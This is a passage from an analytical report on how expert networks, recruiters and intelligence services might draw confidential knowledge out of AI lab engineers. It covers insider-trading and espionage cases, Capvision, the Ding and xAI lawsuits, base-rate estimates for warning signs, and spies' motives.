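Safety research is a stronger reason to keep publishing. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind's new approach particularly affected studies that could expose weaknesses in its products. Outside researchers need such studies to test whether a weakness is real and whether other companies' models share it. They also need to know whom to contact when they find another weakness. A lab could protect its training methods and still publish safety research under its authors' names.

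## Expert-network calls and other paid advice

The public profiles that could lead an intelligence service to an AI engineer are just as useful to investors, some of whom will pay for an hour of her time. They often find people like her through an expert network, a firm that sells clients conversations with industry insiders. If these networks do a lot of honest business, it is normal for a stranger to offer money and ask technical questions, and a hostile offer could pass for an honest one.

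### How a call works

A client brings the network a question. For example, a fund considering an investment in data centres might want to know how often AI chips fail. The network's staff search their own database and sites such as LinkedIn for people likely to know the answer, write to them, and ask some screening questions. *How do Expert Networks operate?*, by Inex One, which runs a marketplace for these calls, compares this work to headhunting. The client chooses an expert from the people the network has found, talks to them by phone for about an hour, and pays the network, which pays the expert.

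Experts seem to get a few hundred dollars an hour. Built In, a jobs site, gives $300 as an example for GLG, the oldest and largest network. According to a 2023 report carried by KTVZ, a former client of Capvision, a Chinese network, said the company charged just over $1,000 an hour and kept most of the money. Prices vary with the business model. Asplund reports in *Engineering leader at Tegus on building a data platform for expert interviews* call fees of only $300 to $400 at Tegus, which earned more by selling access to its transcripts at $25,000 a seat.

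Tegus now belongs to the research company AlphaSense, which advertises more than 260,000 of its transcripts. Once an expert's call goes into such a library, any future subscriber can read what she said without contacting her.

The expert may learn very little about the client. GLG controls what client information its experts receive and makes them promise to keep it confidential, which is reasonable because a fund doesn't want the market to know what it is about to buy. AlphaSense's *AI Led Expert Calls FAQs* describes a newer service in which a computer program phones the expert and the client cannot join the call. Even an expert who knows the client's name may not know who wants the answer. Consulting firms mostly do research for somebody else, and Friberg estimates in *Who uses expert networks?* that they account for about 46% of spending on expert networks.

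### The rules against disclosure

GLG makes its experts sign terms every year confirming that their other agreements allow them to consult and promising not to reveal confidential information. They also take a yearly course on what "confidential" means. If a call turns to something they cannot discuss, they must end it. GLG still pays them for the time they had set aside if they report the problem, so they don't lose that pay by ending the call.

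GLG also bars current employees from projects about their own employer, and most need the employer's written consent for written, in-depth or continuing work. A lab that doesn't want its staff to take calls can tell GLG, which keeps a database of employers' preferences. But an engineer could still join a one-hour call about AI training in general, and might answer from what she had seen at work that week.

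Many investment firms wait, often for six months, after someone leaves a company before asking them about it. The delay works better for financial information than for technical knowledge. A quarterly sales figure is worth nothing to a trader after six months, but an unpublished training method could still save a rival a great deal of computation. The engineer's duty to keep the method secret normally outlasts the waiting period, but it is mostly up to her to notice when a question touches on the method.

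The rules are also written for clients who fear receiving secrets. GLG reminds experts that a careless disclosure could force an investment client to discard its research or stop trading in a company's shares. An intelligence service doesn't face that risk. Some honest clients also have less to fear. Inex One points out that insider-trading rules affect investors in public markets more than corporate strategists.

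GLG explains at length how it screens experts, but not how it checks who is behind a client. Networks can misjudge even the experts. Inex One's *Research insights* describes a group of computer science undergraduates who posed as senior former employees of leading technology companies, hoping to get paid calls. A false client would need, among other things, a contract and a bank account, but a real company acting for someone else would already have both.

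### Four questions to a former engineer

Suppose an engineer kept training runs going at a frontier lab for three years and left eight months ago. An expert network offers her a call with an unnamed client interested in AI data centres. The client asks four questions.

- "Why do large training runs break down, and how do teams usually recover?" This is general expertise. Chips and cables fail everywhere, engineers discuss the remedies openly, and Meta has published failure figures for one of its Llama models.
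- "What share of a chip's theoretical speed should I expect in a large run?" This one is doubtful. She can safely repeat published figures, but if she corrects them to match what she saw at the lab, she is disclosing the lab's figure.
- "Do labs now spend more computing power on reinforcement learning than on pretraining?" This is also doubtful, although it sounds like a question about the whole industry. She has worked at only one frontier lab, so her confident "yes" would mostly describe that lab.
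- "What did your team change when its last big run stalled?" The answer is confidential, unless the lab has published it. The client wants a particular method and the experience behind it, and her duty to protect them did not end when she left.

The answer to the second question may look harmless, but it can reveal how much computation went into the model. Suppose the client already knows from public sources that the lab used about 50,000 chips for 60 days, and that each chip can in theory perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, the chips would have performed 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Real runs are slower, and if the client can only guess that the chips achieved between 20% and 50% of their top speed, the total could be anywhere from 5 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶. If the engineer says "about 40%", the client can put the total at roughly 10²⁶ without having asked her for it.

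A compliance officer who read the transcript would probably object to the fourth question but might well allow the second. The officer also sees only one call. A client can ask several former colleagues one question each, perhaps through different networks, and only the client will have all the answers. Investors do this lawfully to check what they hear.

### The American insider-trading cases

Experts have sold secrets through these networks before. Between 2009 and 2013, US prosecutors charged hedge fund traders and the people who supplied them with company information. Several of the cases involved Primary Global Research, a California network. In 2011, New York juries convicted one of its salesmen and a consultant who had passed on chip companies' results before they were published.

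An executive at Flextronics, an Apple supplier, pleaded guilty the same year. While consulting through Primary Global, he had talked about a secret Apple product that turned out to be the iPad. His case is perhaps the closest to what an AI lab would fear, because he revealed Apple's product plans without working for Apple.

In another case, a trader used an expert network to meet a doctor who was overseeing the safety of an Alzheimer's drug trial. They spoke dozens of times, and the trader learned the disappointing results before the public did. A jury convicted the trader in 2014. The doctor had started with consultations that looked legitimate, much as targets do in the cultivation cases that security agencies describe.

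These prosecutions showed that some experts would break confidentiality for money or for a valued relationship, and that staff at a network could take part. But the buyers wanted to trade shares, and prosecutors did not allege that they were working for a foreign state. GLG says in its company history that the prosecutions brought the industry more scrutiny and that clients increasingly valued its compliance programme. This probably helps explain why networks focus so much on information that could move a share price, although much of what an AI engineer knows would not affect one.

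### Capvision

China has accused an expert network of leaking state secrets. In May 2023 the state broadcaster CCTV announced an investigation into Capvision, which ran the country's largest network, according to BusinessLIVE (2023). The East is Read's *China publicizes State Security investigation into consulting firm Capvision* translates CCTV's programme, which describes two experts in some detail.

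The first, a senior researcher at a state-owned company whom CCTV called only Han, joined in 2015 although his employer forbade outside work. In his third consultation, the client asked about a product's costs and profits. Han refused to answer, saying these were trade secrets. Capvision soon phoned him and offered to double his fee if he filled in a form with the answers. He went on to do more than a hundred consultations. He had told Capvision he would not advise foreign clients, but he found out, only by chance, that over 60% of the consultations were for clients overseas.

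Han eventually downloaded nearly 5,000 files from his employer's network. Officials decided that he had supplied three state secrets, 13 pieces of intelligence and 18 commercial secrets. More than half of these items were commercial, which makes his position more like an AI engineer's than the charge suggests. A court sentenced him to six years in prison.

The second expert, Lei, had an online résumé that described his work at a defence company. Chinese authorities accuse him of revealing military secrets in a call in July 2020. Capvision normally held calls on its own telephone system, but it told Lei that this client wanted to use a different one and that no Capvision employee would take part. The client then asked how many of a certain military aircraft there were.

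CCTV also alleged that project managers often skipped the legal review, and that Capvision let some experts use false names and other people's bank accounts. In its 2022 share prospectus, Capvision said that it paid experts without knowing the content of their calls, according to the South China Morning Post. The two accounts may be compatible, because a network that doesn't listen to calls can still learn from an annoyed client that an expert has refused to answer.

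All of this comes from a state broadcaster and the security officers it interviewed. RTHK (2023) reported that the European Union's ambassador expressed concern about China's investigations of consultancies, and a commentator in Radio Free Asia's *China targets foreign-linked consultancy firm for ‘endangering national security’* (2023) saw the raid as a warning to Western companies. The Wire China's *The Consultant Crackdown* (2023) described Beijing as making a spectacle of a firm with many state-connected investors. After the broadcast, Capvision declared that "national interests come first" and promised to follow government policy, but a company in its position had little choice but to say so.

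Han's conviction is the best-established part of the story. CCTV named none of his clients and did not show that any foreign intelligence service had received his information. It claimed only that some of Capvision's foreign customers had close ties to governments, armed forces and intelligence agencies. Still, if its account of Han is roughly right, a real network can do much of a cultivator's work without knowing or caring who the client is. It can find the expert, hide the client and persuade the expert to continue when he hesitates.

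### A hidden client and a fake consultancy

Capvision was a real expert network with real customers. A hidden client of such a network may deceive the network as well as the expert, and the expert learns nothing about the client by confirming that the network exists. A fake consultancy is a cover company set up to deceive the expert, and it has no honest clients and no compliance staff who might stop a call.

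The FBI seized the web domains of 13 such firms in June 2026, a week after the Five Eyes agencies published their bulletin about cover companies. According to the Justice Department, Assistant Director Roman Rozhavsky accused China's intelligence services of using them to trick, recruit or coerce current and former security clearance holders. ClearanceJobs' *FBI Seizes 13 Fake Consulting Websites Used to Target Security Clearance Holders* (2026) reported that the people behind the sites allegedly began creating the firms in late 2023, so some may have been more than two years old by the time of the seizure.

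Checking that a firm's staff existed might not have exposed the deception. The people who set up the firms used stolen identities as well as invented ones, according to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute that drew on the FBI's affidavit. A month later, FDD's *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026) described a wider network of dubious consulting sites. The institute suspects that these are fronts but has not proved it.

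A single call through a real expert network suits elicitation, because the expert expects an hour of detailed questions from a stranger. A fake consultancy is better for cultivation, since it can keep commissioning work for months and decide what to ask next. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer whom a US court sentenced to 20 years in prison in 2019, was first drawn in through social media by what looked like foreign-policy consulting, according to The American Bazaar. Han's hundred consultations suggest that a long relationship can also develop through a real network.

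The FBI's warning now also covers company secrets. According to the law firm Steptoe, Rozhavsky described in a video from the first half of 2026 online consulting companies that start by asking for harmless research papers and later want classified or proprietary information. Another law firm, Ward & Berry, writes that foreign collectors also use expert consultations to draw information out of defence contractors. Neither firm describes a case at an AI lab.

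### How often such a request is hostile

Rozhavsky went further in the same warning, saying that someone who asks you to write a white paper or consult on something is "usually a foreign intelligence officer or one of their agents". The quotation comes from Citizen Portal, a summary site that misspells his name, so the wording may not be exact. If he meant consulting requests in general, the claim is very hard to believe, because the market for legitimate consulting is so large.

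Inex One puts the industry's sales at $3 billion in 2025, and Friberg, its chief executive, estimates that about 11,200 firms use expert networks in 2026. The company profits from making the market look large. But GLG's *Form S-1* (2021), filed with the US financial regulator, lists over 2,700 client firms and reports more than a million interactions with its experts in 2020 alone, including surveys.

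If only a third of the $3 billion came from calls, at $1,000 each, networks arranged about a million calls a year. Inex One says that networks may speak to 10 to 20 other people for every expert they recruit. Many calls go to experts the network already knows, but even if only one call in ten needed a new search, networks would approach one to two million people a year in good faith. Intelligence services would have to send more requests than that for most requests to be hostile. The British figure of more than 10,000 disguised approaches is about a hundred times smaller, though it covers only one country and only the approaches MI5 knew about.

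The claim is more plausible for offers that ask a stranger with a security clearance to write a vague paper on defence policy. Few honest firms need such a paper, so a large share of these offers could well be hostile. John Eisenberg, a senior Justice Department official, gave more careful advice when he urged "extreme caution" about offers of easy income for vague consulting work, according to the department. A request to discuss chip failures for an hour is specific, and many investors would have a use for the answer.

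A hostile request is harder to notice because so many requests are honest, and the fee offered may not distinguish it. The $300 an article offered to ICIJ's reporters is close to what an expert might earn for an hour on the phone. The $2,000 an hour in the "VAGue Focus" case would stand out more, although some senior experts charge high fees.

### What is known about AI labs

These numbers cover the whole economy, and nobody seems to have published a count of how often AI staff receive such offers. Investors have good reason to want calls with people who have worked at frontier labs, because so much money depends on the labs' progress. Expert networks already recruit large numbers of technology experts, so they probably approach AI engineers too, but that is an inference from the rest of the market.

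Employment contracts at frontier labs very likely restrict outside work and the use of confidential information, but none of the leading labs appears to have published a policy on paid expert calls, so their rules are hard to assess. Many staff may not want the work, since $300 is not much to a well-paid researcher. It might appeal more to a contractor, or to a former employee who enjoys being asked for advice.

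No leak from an AI lab through an expert network is publicly known, but a lab might never trace a rival's good idea to a phone call, and the expert might not realise she had disclosed anything. In the closest recent case, which did not involve paid advice, OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in Sinkewicz (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*.

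## Frequent job changes and recruiting as cover for an approach

AI engineers probably hear from recruiters more often than from expert networks, and a recruiter has a better excuse for asking about their work. Nobody seems to have published a count of recruiting messages, but the labs have grown so fast and hired so many people from one another that their recruiters must send a great many.

### How often people move, and for how much

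The investment firm SignalFire (2025) studied job moves in a database of 650 million professionals. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%, according to Fortune (2025). Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

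*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from Zeki, covering 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2023, DeepMind was hiring about 12 people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring only about two. In 2025, the number of hires per departure was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Zeki also estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic.

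A team of 1,000 growing at 152% a year becomes a team of 2,520 in one year. If 22 people arrive for every one who leaves, the lab has to hire about 1,590 people in that year. If its recruiters write to ten people for each hire, they send roughly 16,000 messages. At least ten companies are competing for the same kind of person.

Senior people also change jobs. In June 2026, Google lost two within a day of each other. Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. That summer, another co-founder left the startup Thinking Machines, the fourth to do so within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Days later, the co-founder was reportedly returning to OpenAI.

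Companies seldom publish individual offers, so the known figures are mostly for extreme cases. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer disputed this, saying that only a few leadership roles commanded a premium. Mark Zuckerberg often made the offers himself that summer, according to OODA Loop, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match them because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues without offers. After a year of such stories, an AI engineer has little reason to doubt a stranger's message just because it mentions a lot of money.

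### Why employers in California cannot stop a move

A non-compete agreement is a promise not to work for a rival for some time after leaving a job. California has refused to enforce most of them since 1872, with the main exception being for people who sell a business. Since 2024 the rule has also covered agreements that employees signed in other states, and an employer who tries to enforce a void agreement breaks the law. California's courts have also declined to block a move merely because the person would find it hard to avoid using what they know in the new job.

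OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California. An engineer there can leave one lab on Friday and join another on Monday. She must still keep her old employer's trade secrets, but nobody can check what she remembers. When xAI sued OpenAI over employees leaving xAI, OpenAI defended their "right to leave and work elsewhere".

California's law only partly explains the frequent job changes. DeepMind is based in London, and English courts will enforce a non-compete if its terms are reasonable. Fortune's 2025 article describes labs using strict non-competes to keep researchers, yet DeepMind has lost many of its researchers anyway.

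### Four purposes behind the same message

Four kinds of sender might write, "I've been following your work on training infrastructure. Would you be open to a confidential chat about a senior role?"

| Purpose | What the sender wants | Where the recipient ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Honest hiring | The person's future work | With the new employer |
| Hiring to obtain a rival's secrets | Files or methods from the current employer | With the new employer, if the job is real |
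| State talent programme | Skills and technology for the country's economy | Usually in that country, sometimes part-time |
| Intelligence recruitment | A continuing supply of information or access | Often in the job they already have |

An honest recruiter eventually wants the candidate to resign, whereas an intelligence officer usually gains more if the candidate stays in her job. This difference is a useful clue, but it comes late, because both may only want to talk for the first few weeks.

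The New York Times found that corporate competitors and several governments threaten AI companies' secrets, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026).

Talent programmes are the hardest of the four to classify. Many governments pay to attract scientists, and joining such a programme is not spying. It can become a crime if the scientist brings along an employer's secrets or hides the money from a funding agency that requires disclosure. Prosecutors can also misread what happened. In 2021 the US Justice Department dropped its case against a medical researcher accused of hiding money from a Chinese programme, according to the American Institute of Physics. His lawyer said he had disclosed the money to his employer.

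### Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google in 2019 and developed software for the data centres that train its large models. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which summarises the 2024 indictment, he began copying confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022. On 13 June the chief executive of a young Chinese technology company sent him emails indicating that the company had offered him the post of chief technology officer. Newser's *Feds* reported pay of about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares.

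He then spent five months in China, where he took part in meetings to raise money for the company. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and in November he presented it to investors in Beijing. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither company, according to Fortune (2024). Google learned of the Beijing presentation three days after he resigned.

On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* put the material at more than 2,000 pages. Prosecutors also cited 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

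On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven of Ding's espionage convictions, though many accounts still describe him as a convicted economic spy. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). One problem for the prosecution was that its evidence that Ding meant to work with Chinese state bodies came from September and October 2023, months after he had finished uploading the files. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

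The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing (MLex, October, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding's lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*).

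It is unclear whether anyone cultivated him. Prosecutors say a Chinese company was courting him when the thefts began. The company's emails arrived 23 days after the first upload, but they concerned an offer already made, so the talks could have started earlier. Nothing made public shows that the company asked for Google's files or that an intelligence officer was involved. The Standard's *Ex Googler charged by US with espionage to boost AI in China* reports that Google said he had acted alone. He also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, but only in late 2023, long after he had copied the files.

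Chhabria's ruling doesn't settle whether anyone cultivated Ding. Earlier in the case, he had held that the economic espionage law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, as Courthouse News Service reported. So even if the seven convictions had been upheld, they would not have shown that anyone recruited Ding.

In October 2026 the US government sanctioned Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three of the firm's partnerships, accusing them of taking part in or supporting significant theft of trade secrets, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The company that had offered Ding a job was not sanctioned. On the public record, his case looks most like that of an engineer who received an ordinary job offer and wanted to found a company with his employer's technology.

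### xAI's suit against OpenAI

*OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (Courthouse News Service, 2026) reports that eight engineers and executives left Elon Musk's xAI in quick succession in summer 2025, nearly all for OpenAI. xAI sued one of the engineers that August and OpenAI a month later. It alleged that the engineer had uploaded its entire source code to a personal account while OpenAI was recruiting him, and had revealed secrets in a presentation during his interviews. *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (The Next Web, 2026) describes xAI's claim that OpenAI wanted the secrets because it was "lagging" in the reinforcement learning methods he understood. OpenAI withdrew its job offer, and he never worked there. He denies wrongdoing, and xAI's separate suit against him was still active in June 2026.

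xAI alleged that OpenAI's recruiter had messaged the engineer on Signal, an encrypted app, and had reacted happily to an unknown remark at about the time of one of the downloads. These details might alarm a security officer. Judge Rita Lin gave her tentative view, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), that they did not make it plausible that OpenAI had encouraged a theft. She dismissed the case in February and again, for good, on 15 June.

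xAI had treated the interview itself as an attempt to extract secrets. Lin called asking about previous work "a routine part of the hiring process", according to MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026). If courts held otherwise, she reasoned, employers could face liability whenever they asked about a candidate's past work, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. A trade-secret lawyer quoted by the law firm Beck Reed Riden explained that suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting and even downloaded files are not enough. xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets.

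OpenAI approached the engineer the way companies approach job candidates, and xAI did not allege that an intelligence service was involved. Lin ruled on the allegations alone, before any trial, so no court has established what he said in the interview. But her reasoning supports the claim that a hostile approach can look ordinary. If a rival may lawfully ask a candidate about his work over an encrypted app, the candidate can't infer much about who is asking from the questions or the use of encryption.

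### What interviews draw out

No compliance officer listens in on a job interview, and the candidate is trying to impress. "Tell me about a hard problem you solved recently" is a standard question. The most impressive answer is specific and recent, so it's likely to be confidential. "What did you try first?" leads to the experiments that failed, and "How did you know it would hold up at scale?" leads to the size of the training run. An interviewer can ask these questions openly because the candidate expects to be tested and may not get the job if she refuses to answer.

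A candidate can often show the same skill with a published example as with her current work. An honest employer should be happy with that, since it doesn't want to defend a lawsuit like xAI's. An interviewer who keeps asking about her current team's work has either forgotten this legal risk or doesn't face it.

Candidates also have good reasons to hide interviews from their employer. A manager who learns that an employee is looking elsewhere may pass them over for promotion or move them off an important project. So candidates use a personal phone and email address, take the call at home and tell no one at work. Most people who hide an interview are only protecting their careers, unlike Ding, who concealed his roles in two companies.

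A hostile recruiter benefits from candidates' discretion about job searches without having to ask for it. Colleagues who received the same message don't tell each other, and the lab's security team may never hear of it. A candidate who later becomes suspicious must admit to job-hunting, and perhaps to saying too much, to report the approach. Fake applicants may also try to deceive labs into hiring them.

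### How much a warning sign is worth

Suppose one recruiter message in 2,000 is hostile, and a warning sign, such as a quick move to an encrypted app, appears in 60% of hostile messages and 5% of honest ones. These numbers are assumptions, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Out of two million messages, 1,000 would be hostile and 1,999,000 honest. The sign would appear in 600 of the hostile messages and 99,950 of the honest ones. It would therefore multiply the odds that a message is hostile by 12, but only 600 of the 100,550 messages with the sign, or about 0.6%, would be hostile.

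Further signs help a lot if they are independent, because each one multiplies the odds of hostility by 12 again. From starting odds of 1 to 1,999, the chance that the message is hostile rises to 0.6% with one sign, 6.7% with two and about 46% with three, so even then the message is slightly more likely to be genuine.

Signs are independent here if, among honest messages, having one sign makes the others no more likely, and the same is true among hostile messages. Real signs often aren't independent. An honest new startup might refuse to name itself, have almost no website and insist on Signal, all because it is hiding from competitors.

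If half of the honest messages with one sign also had a second, and half of those had a third, about 25,000 honest messages would show all three instead of 250. If the number of hostile messages with all three stayed at 216, the chance that such a message is hostile would be 0.9% rather than 46%. Signs may cluster in hostile messages too, but even if all 600 hostile messages with one sign had the other two, the chance would be only 2.3%.

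One strong sign can be stronger evidence than two weak ones. If a company has never heard of the recruiter who claims to represent it, there are few innocent explanations. If this were true of 60% of hostile messages but only one in a thousand honest ones, it would by itself raise the chance that a message is hostile to 23%.

The starting estimate of how many messages are hostile matters just as much. For an engineer whose work a foreign service particularly wants, perhaps one message in 200 is hostile. One ordinary sign would then raise the probability that a message is hostile to 5.7%, and three independent signs would raise it to about 90%. She would still be unwise to wait for all three, because under the same assumptions 78% of hostile messages would not show all three.

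### If a rival can simply hire

A rival lab in San Francisco has little reason to cultivate engineers in secret, because people who change jobs this often carry much of what they know to competitors. The lab can lawfully hire them and gain their tacit knowledge as well as facts. After Lin's ruling, it can also ask candidates about their past work with little fear of liability for the question alone. Befriending an engineer under a false name would get the lab less than hiring would, and would risk a lawsuit or prosecution.

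Foreign employers have fewer options for hiring AI researchers. Fortune (2026) observed in January that Chinese labs were not competing for the same pool of talent as the leading American ones. Researchers may not want to move abroad, or may worry about how US export controls would affect their work. Some will still consider moving, as Ding did, and a government that can recruit them openly through a talent programme has less need for spies.

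An intelligence service may still prefer a source who stays at the lab and keeps learning its plans, but frequent job changes make cultivating one riskier. The service could spend a year on someone who then leaves for a startup with nothing it wants. But many people who leave one frontier lab join another, and a source who did so would know how both work.

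## Money, ideology, coercion and ego as motives

A service that has found the right engineer still has to give her a reason to share what she knows. Intelligence officers traditionally sort these reasons under the initials MICE, for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Coercion includes blackmail, and ego usually covers grudges as well as vanity. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces the list to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. The idea was probably familiar before he wrote it down.

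Randy Burkett, in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, argued in the CIA's journal in 2013 that MICE had outlived its usefulness because it made officers look for weaknesses and misread the people they recruited. One of his examples is Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 to sell some names for $50,000. Ames was trying to avoid bankruptcy and meant to sell names only once. The KGB's Victor Cherkashin paid him, told him that his safety was the KGB's only concern, and asked how it could protect him without knowing who might inform on him. Ames then listed almost every source the CIA had in the Soviet Union, though his debts explain only why he first went to the embassy.

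Burkett's alternative is RASCLS, six principles of influence that he took from the psychologist Robert Cialdini:

- Reciprocation: people feel obliged to return a favour.
- Authority: they tend to go along with someone who seems important or expert.
- Scarcity: an offer looks better when it is about to disappear.
- Commitment and consistency: after agreeing to something small, people find it easier to agree to more of the same.
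- Liking: they help people they like, especially people who resemble them.
- Social proof: they take their cue from what others do.

MICE and RASCLS are less opposed than Burkett suggests, because MICE describes what a person wants and RASCLS describes how someone else gets them to agree. Burkett's evidence is also indirect, since Cialdini studied everyday persuasion and Burkett applies his principles to famous spies in hindsight. Still, if Burkett is even partly right, a cultivator doesn't need to find someone with debts or a grudge, because the six principles work on almost everyone.

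### What convicted spies wanted

The most detailed public figures come from Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), a report for a US Defense Department research centre. She studied 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences, grouped them by when they began, and judged each person's main motive from published sources.

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
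|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Of the 67 people in the latest group, 45 had more than one motive. Money played a part for 37 of the 67, divided loyalties (putting another country or a cause before the United States) for 30, ingratiation (trying to win someone's favour) for 22, disgruntlement for 20 and recognition for 18. Recognition was hardly ever the main motive.

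Herbig calls these judgements subjective, and spies often describe their motives in a favourable light after their arrest. Some of the rise in divided loyalties may also arise because she counts press leaks and breaches of export controls as espionage, and both are more common among the recent cases. Taylor and Snow (2010), who group nearly all motives under money, ideology, ingratiation and disgruntlement, thought that ideology and ingratiation were becoming less important, but divided loyalties are more common in Herbig's latest group.

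In a newer study, the Swedish Defence Research Agency examined 70 people convicted of espionage in Europe between 2008 and 2024. Their motives broadly fitted MICE, and more than half had received money, according to Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*. Nordic Defence Sector adds that some were unhappy with their employer and that a third worked with others, such as partners or colleagues. Russia was behind 47 of the 70 cases, so the study is weaker evidence of how China or a business competitor might recruit someone.

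### Why AI engineers may be different

Most of the people Herbig studied were not cultivated. In her latest group, 60% volunteered, family or friends recruited about 16%, and foreign intelligence services recruited only about a quarter, or some 16 people in 25 years.

Nearly all the convicted spies who have been studied knew they were breaking the law. Someone who gives away a secret in conversation without noticing will rarely end up in court, so these studies leave out the people on whom elicitation works best. Many of those convicted had government jobs and had passed security checks that look for debt and other problems, whereas most AI engineers have never had a security clearance. The idea of divided loyalties is also hard to apply to AI labs. Herbig applies it to American citizens, but the labs hire from many countries, and an employee can owe a company confidentiality without owing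 its government allegiance.

Spying is also rare. Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason. If spies were three times as likely as their colleagues to hold a grudge against their employer, an employee with a grudge would have at most about a 3 in 100,000 chance of being a spy. The rate among AI staff could be much higher, since trade secrets are less well protected than state secrets and the figures omit undetected spies, but motives would still explain a spy's conduct far better than they would predict it.

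No public study appears to have measured any of these motives among AI staff, so the arguments below are about what might motivate them.

### Money

The usual payments for spying are small compared with what staff at frontier labs earn. Korbein Schultz, a US Army intelligence analyst, received $42,000 over about two years for material that included plans for defending Taiwan, according to Court Watch. In the most recent group of spies in Herbig's sample, nobody made a million dollars and 68% received nothing. However, across her whole sample, the authorities stopped about half of the unpaid spies before they could hand anything over.

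For an engineer who would forfeit $2 million in shares if her lab caught and fired her, the $42,000 Schultz received would be worth the risk only if she thought the chance of being caught was below 2.1% (42,000 divided by 2,000,000), even ignoring her salary and the possibility of prison. A service could offer more. Ames made an estimated $2.7 million, and a method that halves the cost of a $1 billion training run is worth far more than a spy's usual fee. But a researcher who knows something that valuable can probably get a very large sum legally by changing jobs.

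Money can still be a motive for highly paid people. They can have gambling debts or an expensive divorce, and they can't cover either with shares they are not yet allowed to sell. Lab staff also compare themselves with one another. When a company's value has risen quickly, an early employee's shares may be worth many times those of a colleague who does the same work. Ames later said that he wanted the money "because of what it said about me", meaning that he was not a failure. A well-paid engineer who sits next to a multimillionaire could feel something similar.

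### Ideology

According to Burkett, counterintelligence officers consider a spy who acts from belief a much greater threat than one who acts for money. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for 16 years and received no salary for it.

Mulligan, the former CIA officer, writes that many potential sources in AI are "conflicted about their AI work". He thinks some would respond to the argument that the West must win an AI race with China. He thinks others consider that race trivial compared with the danger AI poses to humanity, and would want to hear that only the United States can develop AI carefully. He offers this as advice to American officers and has no data on how many people feel either way. Another country's intelligence service could make the same argument about its own government.

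The worry is real. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher who said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". None of this reporting connects the worry to espionage.

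Theodore Hall, a young physicist on the American atomic bomb project, gave information to the Soviet Union and later said he did so because he feared an American monopoly on the weapon. An AI researcher who thinks no single country should control AI could reason the same way. But a researcher who thinks the technology itself is too dangerous has a strong reason not to share secrets, because giving the method to a second developer would increase the danger.

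Many AI researchers believe in open science, but secretly giving a method to one government does very little to make it available to everybody. A researcher who wants more openness can move to a university or to a company that publishes more.

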